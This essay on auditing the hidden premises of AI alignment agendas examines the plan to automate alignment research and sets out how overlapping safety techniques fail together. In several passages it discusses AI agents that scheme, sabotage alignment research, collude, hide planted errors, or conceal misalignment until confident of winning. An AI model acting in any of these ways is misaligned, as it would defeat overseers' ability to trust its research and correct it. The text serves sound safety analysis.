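# Using simulated outsiders to find the hidden premises of alignment research agendas

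## What hidden premises are and why outsiders are asked to find them

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people actually want. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from causing harm, since a system that obeys its owner can still do damage if the owner has bad intentions. Alignment researchers work on very different things. Some study the internals of neural networks to see how they compute, which is called interpretability, while others prove theorems about idealised agents or look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A research agenda is a programme of work of this kind, together with the reasons for thinking that it will help make AI systems safe.

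An agenda consists of a problem, a method and a story of how the method helps. In interpretability, the problem is that a developer cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether the model is deceiving its users. The method is to trace the model's internal computations, and the story is that a developer who can read them will catch the deception before releasing the model. In the automation plan, the problem is that human researchers may work too slowly to keep up with AI progress. The method is to have AI agents take over alignment research, and the story is that the agents will find ways to make AI safe while there is still time to use them. In both agendas, a researcher can do excellent work on the method for years without testing the story.

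### What counts as a hidden premise

A hidden premise is a claim that must be true for an agenda to be worth pursuing, and that its supporters hold but do not state or examine. For example, the automation plan requires that somebody can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. If a supporter writes this claim down and defends it, it is a stated assumption, which may still be false but is open to challenge. It is hidden if the supporter has never thought about it and would notice that the plan needs it only when an outsider asked. Whether a premise is hidden therefore depends on who is relying on it, and one laboratory may overlook a premise that another often debates. A premise is load-bearing if most of the reason for pursuing the agenda would disappear if the premise were false.

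The value judgement "We should accept some risk from automated research in order to get safety results sooner" weighs risk against speed, and no experiment could refute it. But value judgements can't always be cleanly separated from factual claims. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), pointed out that many technical decisions in research depend on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. Someone who declares an AI system safe after a hundred tests, where a colleague would want ten thousand, may disagree with the colleague only about the stakes. It is therefore worth asking whether an apparent value judgement rests on a factual claim, and whether an apparent factual claim rests on a value judgement.

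A simplification is not a hidden premise if everybody who uses it knows it is false. Scientists often use such simplifications, and Angela Potochnik has argued that they are right to, because they seek understanding more than literal truth. Adam Shimi noted in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) that cryptographers get most of their guarantees by assuming that an attacker can run only computations whose length grows moderately with the size of the problem. Cryptographers state this assumption openly and acknowledge that the guarantees don't hold without it. The problem arises when someone assumes a limit to make a proof work and then comes to believe that the limit holds in the real world.

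### Why members miss what they all believe

The philosopher Helen Longino's influential account of how assumptions escape notice in science starts from a gap between data and theory. Suppose researchers find that a certain hormone and a certain behaviour occur together. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only on the assumption that hormones regulate the processes in which they turn up, rather than being by-products of them. Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that data bear on any hypothesis only through background assumptions, which the scientists relying on them mostly take for granted and leave unstated. Many different assumptions can fill the same gap, as Longino wrote in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001). In alignment research, for example, if a model behaves well in a thousand tests, that is good evidence of safety to a researcher who assumes that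 it behaves the same way outside the tests, but hardly evidence at all to one who assumes that a deceptive model would pass them too.

Since nobody can reason without background assumptions, Longino looks for a check on them, and finds it in criticism from people with other points of view. Such criticism has an effect only under certain conditions, and Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets out four:

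- There are publicly recognised forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- The community takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response. Tolerating a dissenter and carrying on as before does not count.
- There are public standards that show whether an objection bears on the community's goals, and critics may challenge the standards too.
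- Intellectual authority is equal, so that agreement comes out of argument and not out of power, money or the exclusion of dissenters.

Longino later called the equality in the fourth condition "tempered". Every perspective starts with some claim to be heard, but a critic who refuses to engage or answer objections can lose equal standing.

In a community that meets all four conditions, a member with a peculiar belief will eventually meet a colleague who doesn't share it, but when every member holds an assumption, there is no such colleague. Longino argues that good internal criticism may even reinforce a shared assumption, because it remains after members have criticized everything else. Members can easily conclude that it survived because it was tested and passed.

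Close contact within a field may make this worse. Kevin Zollman modelled scientific communities as networks and found that those in which everyone talks to everyone had a real chance of settling permanently on the wrong hypothesis. Sparsely connected communities did better, but more slowly. He suggested that something like this led doctors to give up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Zollman's result nearly disappears in models with more members or a bigger difference between the rival hypotheses.

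Longino's remedy is criticism from other communities. She distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, in which a claim has survived scrutiny from every perspective within the community, from a broad one, in which it has also survived scrutiny from outside. An agenda that has survived years of hard argument on the field's own forums is justified at best in the narrow sense. But Longino also notes that the people who could show that a shared assumption isn't self-evident may be too distant, in place or time, to consult. Simulating them is one possible response, though Longino does not propose it. Her argument gives some reason to doubt that it would work, since a community that lacks a perspective may not be able to construct it from its own materials.

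In her view, if an exposed background assumption conflicts with agreed data, or with the community's goals, values or other assumptions, the community has to deal with the conflict. If the assumption merely lacks firm support, the community may keep it but should hold it with less confidence. A premise audit (a deliberate attempt to list an agenda's premises, challenge them and decide what follows) can thus succeed without anyone abandoning the agenda.

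Other philosophers doubt that this works as well as it sounds. *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People* (Dutilh Novaes and Dede, 2025) brings together several of their objections. Miriam Solomon holds that criticism often entrenches people in the positions they already had, and that Longino has not shown through historical cases that her conditions are feasible or effective. Justin Biddle objects that no one with finite time can stay open to every possible challenge. Dutilh Novaes and Dede keep criticism at the centre of science, but they stress that it takes time and carries risks for those who engage in it, and that any large community has to filter what it listens to. Solomon's demand for cases seems the most serious of these objections for anyone planning an audit. Longino convincingly explains how a shared assumption could go unnoticed, but whether outsiders will notice it, and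 whether insiders will then listen, are empirical questions that her argument cannot settle.

### Unchecked assumptions in alignment

Longino writes about science in general, but Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in a June 2022 essay that alignment researchers are in an especially bad position. He took the phrase "epistemological vigilance" from the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who took it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. The phrase means the habit of spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind one's notions, models and experiments. In one of Shimi's examples, a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories chosen in advance and, when they do, treats the result as confirming the categories.

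Shimi listed six assumptions that serve scientists and engineers well in other settings. He thought each was doubtful when an AI system optimises strongly, meaning it pushes the world very hard towards some outcome.

| Assumption | What it amounts to | Why Shimi doubts it for alignment | A field that also has to do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The problem has limits that one can estimate | Only the laws of physics limit how hard an AI system might push | Distributed computing, where a message may take any length of time |
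| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | The systems at issue did not yet exist | Geology and archaeology |
| Iteration | One can fail safely and try again | A single failure could be a catastrophe | Prevention of nuclear war |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Strong optimisation makes improbable states of the world probable | Finance, where one extreme event can outweigh all earlier ones |
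| Closedness | One can study the thing in isolation | A strong optimiser would exploit whatever the model of it leaves out | Computer security, where attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use |
| Newtonian response | A push has a simple, predictable effect | The system would find another route to the same result | Cancer research, where tumours adapt to a blocked pathway |

The assumptions interact, and one interaction shows how a premise can go unnoticed. Most people in alignment admitted that they lacked direct access to the systems they worried about. Some concluded that they should wait until such systems existed and study them then. But this advice makes sense only if a first failure is survivable, so it depends on the iteration assumption, which the people giving it had not examined. Shimi would welcome arguments for any of the six assumptions. He objected to researchers relying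 on one without ever considering it.

Although Shimi was an insider, his method suggests that outsiders are useful, since he made his case by comparing alignment with fields whose practitioners cannot take the same things for granted (see the last column of the table). In the footnotes to *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, he credited most of the points to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and later writers, and called the list provisional. The list also leans towards Conjecture's own position, which he gave in an appendix, that all six assumptions fail by default. Most of the reasons for doubt presuppose an AI system that optimises strongly and that nobody can interrupt, and a reader who rejects that premise will find much of the table less worrying. The row on direct access is also dated, because researchers now experiment on AI agents far more capable than any that existed in 2022,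 though they can still dispute whether these agents are the systems that alignment is about or only stand-ins for them.

### What an outsider noticed

A field's vocabulary can contain a hidden premise. Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field without settled problems and methods. One alignment researcher from outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of the field, noticed that the term appeared almost exclusively in that movement and among the closely related rationalists. Writers elsewhere agreed that alignment needed fresh ideas but did not describe it that way. The researcher suspected that the label reflects the movement more than the problem, and that it is convenient because people who reject every existing paradigm need not read work done within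 one. The researcher had only an impression and no count. The field could still be pre-paradigmatic, but the description is a premise that needs defending.

Koen Holtman, a computing scientist who works on AI safety and is not a rationalist, gives a second example. When people worried about existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future) count who works on alignment, they usually leave out researchers on fairness and self-driving cars. They assume that such work has little bearing on existential risk. Holtman calls this a "somewhat unexamined assumption" and thinks it is entirely wrong.

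But Holtman also gives a reason to be wary of this sort of diagnosis. Another writer had complained that hardly anyone studies how to stop AI systems from colluding with one another, and had blamed a tacit belief that they are bound to collude. Holtman agreed that the topic was neglected, but argued that people avoid empty research areas because the work is lonely and earns few citations or comments, whatever they believe about its prospects. If he is right, an auditor who infers a hidden premise from a gap in the research may be inventing it, and refuting it would not lead anyone to work on the neglected topic.

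### Three outsiders and two questions

An audit can use three kinds of outsider. A researcher can imagine a critic who doesn't share their history and loyalties, and judge the agenda as that critic would. An organisation can recruit a panel from other disciplines, whose members actually hold an outside view. Or someone can instruct a language model to argue as a skeptic. The imagined critic and the language model are simulated outsiders, so they may present views that no one holds.

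Any audit should be judged on two things. The first is whether it found a real premise, meaning something the agenda needs and its supporters hold. A critic who knows little about the field can easily attack a view that nobody holds or repeat a familiar objection. The second is whether the researchers then changed what they work on or how confident they are. There is little direct evidence on this, since no known study has run a language-model audit on an alignment agenda and then tracked what the researchers did. The nearest findings come from charity evaluation, forecasting, intelligence analysis and experiments on group decisions.

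## Writing out what a research agenda takes for granted

Before an outsider can challenge an agenda's premises, someone has to write them down. Summarising the agenda won't do, because a summary repeats what the supporters say, and a hidden premise is something they leave out. The procedure below works from the agenda's reasoning instead:

1. State the agenda's conclusion as something that someone should do or pay for.
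2. List the steps that lead from the work to the benefit.
3. Beside each step, write the claim that has to be true for that step to lead to the next.
4. Negate each claim in turn, and ask whether the agenda would still be worth funding.

An auditor who writes down an agenda's conclusion only as a prediction will miss the premises that only its recommendations need. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with current techniques. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) broke this argument into four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower attempts to control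 it, and that humanity would get no second try. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to ban such work by treaty, which requires two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must sign it now. Barrett and colleagues judged that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two claims far less fully than for the first four.

In the third step, the auditor should look for the weakest claim that the agenda needs. A stronger claim is easier to refute, but the agenda's supporters will rightly ignore the refutation because the agenda doesn't depend on that claim. In the fourth step, the auditor should negate the claim without exaggerating. The negation of "reviewers catch most errors" is "reviewers miss many errors", not "reviewers catch nothing", and an agenda that would fail if reviewers caught nothing may still work if they miss many errors.

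### Six premises of the automation plan

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the automation plan in enough detail to try the procedure on it. In its version, developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help to find out whether the next, more capable generation is scheming. All the agents' and human researchers' findings go into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new generation, which then helps study its own successor. People hand over more of the work each time, until their role resembles that of a funding body judging the results of its grants.

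The conclusion, then, is that developers should rely on AI agents for alignment research and deploy each generation on the strength of the results. Bowkis and colleagues don't give a list of premises, but their account of the plan and of how it could fail yields six:

1. The first generation of agents is not scheming.
2. Each generation is only a little more capable than the one before, so the older agents can do the research that the newer ones require.
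3. Things that researchers can safely measure, such as a model's answers in a test of honesty, show how a more capable model will behave once deployed.
4. Reviewers can tell sound alignment research from research that only looks sound.
5. Errors in different pieces of research are largely independent of one another.
6. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, someone will find out before the mistake does irreparable harm.

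The plan mentions the first two openly, and Bowkis and colleagues set them aside to argue that the plan could fail even if both hold. They mainly dispute the claim about reviewers. Much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one. If developers train agents by rewarding what reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Scientists in other fields have recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Alignment researchers can count on the same kind of correction only if the iteration assumption, which Shimi questioned, holds for them too.

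Negating the premises shows that they matter in different ways. If the first agents are scheming, they could sabotage the research, and little of the plan would be left. If capabilities jump between generations, the agents may find no way to align their successor, but the researchers would know about the failure and could hold the successor back. If reviewers can't recognise sound research, a smaller plan is still possible, in which agents do only work that people can check, such as proofs and code. If errors are shared, individual findings are still useful, but the overall assessment is too confident.

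The independence premise is the easiest to overlook, since it can fail without any single paper being wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming, and all resting on the same unnoticed assumption about what drives agents' behaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a reader starts with even odds, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming than if it is. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If the shared assumption means that nine of the papers add no evidence to the first, the odds against scheming are only two to one, and the chance of scheming is a third.

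The plan only needs whoever combines the research to know how the errors depend on one another. This is a weaker premise than independence, and it is the one an auditor should attribute to the plan. But it may still be hard to satisfy, because the agents share training data, the reviewers share biases, and the dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes wrong at once. The premise is not hidden from everyone, since the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed correlated uncertainty in 2020, but a developer who counts ten favourable papers as ten separate reasons for confidence still relies on it.

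### What the first pass leaves out

The procedure follows the plan's existing steps, so it readily finds the claims that connect them but often misses the ones that shaped the plan as a whole. *Generating Research Questions Through Problematization* (Alvesson and Sandberg, 2011) offers a way to look for those. Alvesson and Sandberg, both management scholars, thought that their colleagues spent too much effort on filling gaps in the literature and too little on questioning its assumptions. In an earlier study of 52 articles from four journals, they had found that every article drew its research question from a gap. Their 2011 paper distinguishes five overlapping types of assumption, which the table illustrates with alignment examples that do not come from the paper.

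| Type | What it is | Example from management research | Possible example from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | An idea that one school of thought accepts as unproblematic | Leadership consists of traits that the leader has | In interpretability, the behaviours that matter for safety correspond to stable patterns inside the model |
| Root metaphor | A broad image of the subject | An organisation is a culture with one set of shared values | AI agents are research staff |
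| Paradigm | A view of what exists and how to study it | Workers' competence and their work are two separate things | Safety is a property of a model, apart from the people and institutions that use it |
| Ideology | A political or moral assumption | Researchers should ask why workers don't work harder | Researchers should ask how safety work can keep up with AI progress |
| Field | An assumption that rival schools share | People make decisions rationally | The catastrophe to prevent would come from superintelligence |

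The metaphor of research staff may explain why the independence premise escapes notice. It is natural to trust a conclusion that ten colleagues reach separately, because they have had different teachers and make different mistakes, whereas ten copies of one model have all had the same training. The ideology example borrows from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who suggested that people who study work should ask why workers work as hard as they do. The matching question for alignment is why AI has to progress so fast that safety research can't keep up. People who want AI agents to align superintelligence share the field assumption with people who want a treaty against building it. Barrett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares's framing of the decision leaves out catastrophes that involve weaker systems, for example through human malice or the erosion of institutions.

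Alvesson and Sandberg warn that a challenge to a very broad assumption can easily be superficial, and that an insightful challenge to an in-house assumption may achieve more. Their typology is also limited for this purpose because they designed it to help scholars produce interesting and influential theories. A theory can be interesting because it contradicts something everybody believes, even if nothing depends on that belief. An auditor who uses the five types to find candidate assumptions still has to negate each one and check whether that weakens the agenda.

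### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence analysts have a more routine method, the Key Assumptions Check. An online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, describes it in four steps. The analysts write down their current view where everyone can see it, list every stated and unstated premise that must be true for the view to be valid, challenge each premise, and keep only those the view really needs. A wiki entry also titled *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson, adds that the group should include outsiders and sort the premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

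The check is close to the procedure above but adds some useful questions. One is whether an assumption may have been true in the past but is less true now. The automation plan's claim about reviewers seems vulnerable to this kind of change. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors agents make today are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify, so the premise could hold when the plan starts and fail partway through. Another is what information would undermine the assumption. For the automation plan, Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research while another team, using its own agents, tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events, which bears directly on whether they could combine research whose errors are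 shared.

The standard example of the check is the Washington-area sniper case of 2002. The working assumption was that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. Analysts using the check would have separated these claims and noticed how weak some of them were. For instance, a credible eyewitness had reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man who had an accomplice and used a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The example explains the method well, but it is not evidence that the method works, because whoever constructed the example knew which assumptions had failed.

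Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, looked for better evidence and found little. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents such methods, called structured analytic techniques, as a help against "the inherent limitations of the human mind", and American agencies greatly expanded their use after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes. Yet *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reports, based on interviews in 2014, that none of the agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few earlier experiments had given mixed results. In a study from 2000, structured testing of hypotheses made analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a study from 2004, a method for comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias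 only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Neither study tested the Key Assumptions Check, but the second result is a reason to doubt that experienced researchers will benefit from a similar exercise.

Artner and colleagues then ran their own pilot review of 63 intelligence documents and found some use of a structured technique in 18 of them.

| Documents | Number read | Number showing some use of a technique |
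|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

One of the CIA assessments relied largely on an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, weighed the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if that assumption was wrong. More generally, the documents that used a technique covered a broader range of outcomes, while the others tended to rest on the assumption that current trends would continue.

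This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers judged a small sample themselves and did not check whether the analyses proved accurate. The most common technique was also writing alternative scenarios, and a document that contains them considers several outcomes by definition. A less prominent observation is more useful for a premise audit. Many of the National Intelligence Council's documents listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses. Analysts can apparently list their assumptions as a formality and carry on as before, which is a good reason to keep the step of negating each one.

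### Multiplying the premises together

With a list of premises in hand, it is tempting to calculate how likely the plan is to work. Suppose that each of the automation plan's six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and that they are independent. The chance that all six hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

or 53%. Someone who finds every premise very plausible should, on these figures, give the plan only slightly better than even odds. The calculation is a helpful corrective, because people who consider premises one at a time rarely notice how quickly small doubts add up. But it is also easy to abuse.

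The premises are probably not independent. If reviewers are good at recognising sound research, for example, they are also more likely to catch an overoptimistic safety assessment in time. If six premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold can be as high as 90%, if they are true or false together, or as low as 40%, if no two can fail at once. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 53%, but this assumes independence, which the person doing the calculation may never have examined. Estimating the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true avoids this problem, because the product of those estimates is the chance that all the premises hold, however they are related.

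The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides the plan. Splitting each premise into two and giving every half 90% lowers the total to 28%, although the plan has not changed. Each half should have a higher probability than the whole premise, but people who work through a long list tend to give each item a similar, cautious number. A hostile auditor can therefore make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting its premises.

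Finally, a plan may have more than one route to success. If the automation plan fails, human researchers might still solve the problem by themselves. Two independent routes with a 53% chance each give a 78% chance that at least one works. If the routes share three of their six premises, the figure drops to 68%, and adding more routes with the same three premises cannot raise it above 73%. Human researchers also need safe measurements to reveal how a more capable model will behave, so the two routes are not fully independent.

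Correlation thus makes a plan more likely to succeed if everything has to go right, and less likely if only one thing does. The second case matters in alignment because many developers rely on defence in depth, stacking several imperfect safeguards in the hope that they won't all fail together.

### Two published lists

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, set out to discover whether the safeguards would fail together. If safety depends on ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and one in ten when they coincide. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

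- training a model on people's ratings of its answers
- training it on another AI's ratings
- having a weaker system supervise a stronger one
- having two AIs debate in front of a human judge
- finding and altering a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act
- iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into parts for AIs to solve and trains new AIs on the results

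For each technique, they asked which of seven general conditions might make it fail. A technique that would fail under a condition assumes that the condition doesn't hold, so their answers show how many techniques depend on each assumption.

| Premise | Techniques that need it, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models extend what they learn in alignment training to new situations in safe ways | 6 | 0 |
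| AI capabilities don't become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models don't become strongly deceptive early in their development | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, doesn't make a model misbehave broadly | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a piece of work is substantially easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems don't collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are willing and able to pay the extra cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

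The techniques that are cheapest for developers to adopt have almost all their weaknesses in common. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few of those weaknesses but cost much more. Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the verdicts are shaky. For example, they mark iterated amplification as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion in their table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion, so the number of shared weaknesses only roughly indicates how correlated the failures are. Still, the exercise replaces a vague worry with specific premises that people can dispute.

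Barrett and colleagues drew up their list for a different purpose, to find "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough to help people understand something. They tried this on the safety case of a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

None of the four candidates from the robotics company passed. They included the assumptions that evidence about human stealth carries over to AI systems and that a model's awareness of its situation has exactly three components. The team also compared the safety case with British guidance on employees who harm their employer, and found that the safety case omitted the possibility of an AI agent influencing staff or helping an outsider get in. Reading another field's checklist is thus an easy way to find premises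 that a list of steps would not reveal.

The four candidates from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fared much better:

- AI capability grows with computing power and data. This passed as a description of the past, with a doubt about whether the trend will continue as far as superintelligence.
- Nobody can inspect or list all the goals that an AI system has learned.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, should be modelled as seeking power.
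- A powerful misaligned system should be modelled as hiding its misalignment until it is confident of winning.

These verdicts look generous. To support the claim about hiding, Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that current models have some awareness of their situation, and the argument that an intelligent system would not reveal goals that people would punish. Awareness would make concealment possible, but it does not show that a system would conceal anything. The label "felicitous falsehood" is also doubtful, because Barrett and colleagues define it as a deliberately inaccurate representation, and Yudkowsky and Soares present these dangers as real. An auditor should treat them as premises.

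Neither list covers alignment research as a whole, and they are most useful together. Barrett and colleagues ask how well supported a premise is for one decision, while Dung and Mai ask how much else would fail if the premise did. The premise that models extend their alignment training safely to new situations does badly on both counts, since six of the seven techniques need it and researchers don't have a good understanding of why models generalise as they do.

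### Extracting premises with a language model

Language models can produce a list of assumptions in minutes. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 experiment in which Scott Roberts had GPT-4 carry out part of the check on a finished intelligence report about North Korean IT workers. A program cut the report into pieces, prompted the model to identify the assumptions in each, merged the answers and removed duplicates. This produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". Roberts thought the model identified assumptions well, but it often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report.

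The program had to divide the report because it was too long for GPT-4 to process at once. Newer models can read far longer documents, so this weakness may matter less now. The experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy. It covered only one report and had no independent list of assumptions to compare with the model's, which matters because a model could list 30 plausible assumptions and still miss the most important one.

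A more basic difficulty is that searching a text favours assumptions that have left some trace in it, and the premises an audit most needs to find may have left none. A supporter of the automation plan could write fifty pages without suggesting that errors in different papers are independent. It therefore seems better to give a model the steps of the plan and ask what each step requires, as in the procedure above, than to ask it which assumptions a document contains. A person would still have to negate each candidate premise and decide whether the plan needs it. That check matters even more for the automation plan, because a model that lists the premises may have the same blind spots as the agents that would do the research.

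## Testing your own premises by imagining an outsider

The person who lists an agenda's premises is often a supporter who believes most of them, and may read the list without questioning any. In an outsider test, you judge your own belief as someone without your history or loyalties would. You can do this alone, so it makes sense to try it before recruiting a panel. The best-known versions come from a critic of religion, a writer on reasoning and a philosopher, and they catch different kinds of mistake.

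### Loftus, Galef and Bostrom

John Loftus, a former minister who became an atheist, devised the Outsider Test for Faith. His argument, which Logically Fallacious' *The Outsider Test For Faith* reproduces, is that rational people in different parts of the world defend different religions, mostly because of their upbringing, and that faith therefore depends overwhelmingly on culture. Why Evolution Is True's *Science vs. religion* (2012) gives the example that we would be Buddhists if we had been born in Mongolia, and would have been Roman Catholics in the Europe of 1000 CE. Loftus therefore asks believers to "Do unto your own faith what you do to other faiths," as quoted in Debunking Christianity's *Rapoport's Rules Meet the Outsider Test*. He means that they should treat their own religion as skeptically as they already treat the others.

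Alignment researchers could have acquired their beliefs in a similar way, for instance by adopting the agenda of the first lab that hired them. But the origin of a belief is only weak evidence against it. A European of the year 1000 wouldn't have believed in germs, but that doesn't make our belief in them false. Loftus's demand for a single standard is more useful, because it applies wherever the belief came from.

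Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) proposes an outsider test for decisions. Kling's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* describes the test as imagining what another person would do if they suddenly found themselves in your situation. The story behind it is about the chip maker Intel, which was losing the memory chip market to Japanese competitors in the mid-1980s. Intel's president, Andy Grove, asked its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that the newcomer would get out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. Intel switched to microprocessors and prospered.

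The question helped Grove and Moore set aside their attachment to the business they had built, even though it gave them no new information about the market. But this is a single case, and people retell it because it ended well. A newcomer might also abandon a good project whose value takes years to recognize.

Galef's double standard test is closer to Loftus's test than her outsider test is. In it, you ask whether you would judge a politician from the other party the same way as one from your own.

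The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that people who have promoted a view for a long time can easily refute most objections, become more confident as a result, and never seriously reconsider the view. As a remedy, Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Write your hypothetical apostasy* that you imagine the world will be destroyed unless you write a single page that persuades a jury that your cherished view is wrong or badly incomplete. A copy of the instructions, *Write Your Hypothetical Apostasy*, adds two conditions. The jury consists of your earlier selves, such as you a year ago, and they believe that someone has bribed you to write the page. You therefore can't appeal to your greater experience and have to find arguments that your earlier selves would accept. You don't have to show the page to anyone, so writing it won't harm your standing with colleagues.

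### Applying the test to the independence premise

A supporter of the automation plan who wants to test its independence premise can combine the three versions into one procedure:

1. Write down the premise, with a number for how far you believe it.
2. Find a similar claim that you doubt when other people make it. Write down what evidence you would want from them, and check whether you have it for your own premise.
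3. Imagine that a competent newcomer who shares your goal takes over your job today, and write down what they would do first.
4. Assume that the premise has turned out to be false, and write a page explaining why to yourself a year ago.
5. Make a second estimate in the light of that page, and average it with the first.
6. Negate each new claim that came up, and keep those the agenda needs.

Writing down what you imagine matters because it is easy to skip the imagining. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023) gives the example of a child who has hit another child and claims he wouldn't mind being hit himself. He probably hasn't pictured being hit.

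Each of the ten papers by AI agents would by itself double the odds against scheming. The supporter starts with even odds and guesses that, allowing for some overlap, the ten are worth eight independent papers. That makes the odds against scheming 2⁸, or 256, to one, which is a 0.4% chance of scheming.

For the second step, the supporter can look at defence in depth. Alignment researchers often won't accept that a stack of safeguards makes disaster unlikely until someone has shown that the safeguards won't fail together. By the same standard, the supporter should want to know how often the agents' papers have been wrong in the same way, and may well have no figures on this. Loftus's question thus reveals that the supporter worries about correlated errors in other people's safeguards but not in their own evidence.

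Galef's question leads to an action, because a new head of research who learned that one model had written all ten papers would probably commission an eleventh from a different model, or from people, before counting anything. The supporter may object that the laboratory has built its whole research process around one model. That would make the eleventh paper inconvenient, but it has no bearing on whether the first ten are independent.

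The page for the earlier self is harder to write. The earlier self will point out that the ten papers reached the same conclusion by different methods. The reply has to be that this isn't reassuring, because papers with a shared error would also agree. The supporter has been treating agreement as a sign of independence, a premise missing from the original list. The earlier self may also bring up the exercise with hidden errors. But that exercise reveals little about mistakes that nobody recognises as mistakes, because people can plant only errors they have thought of.

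After writing the page, the supporter might guess that the ten papers are worth only two. The odds against scheming are then four to one, a 20% chance of scheming. If both guesses seem equally likely, the overall chance is the average of 0.4% and 20%, or about 10%. Averaging the numbers of papers instead would give five papers and a chance of only 3%. That understates the danger, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that the papers are worth very little.

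This example was easy to construct because alignment researchers already discuss correlated errors. It does not show that the procedure would help someone who had never heard of correlated errors find the premise.

### Experiments on imagined disagreement

Experiments on related exercises mostly measure numerical estimates or judgements of evidence. None of those described here measured whether people discover premises they have never stated, so they are more relevant to the later steps of the procedure than to the search for hidden premises.

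The classic study is *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Its two experiments, with 150 participants in total, examined how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting participants to consider the opposite of what they believed reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Supporters of a research agenda should therefore expect resolving to be objective to help less than following a specific instruction to consider that a premise is false.

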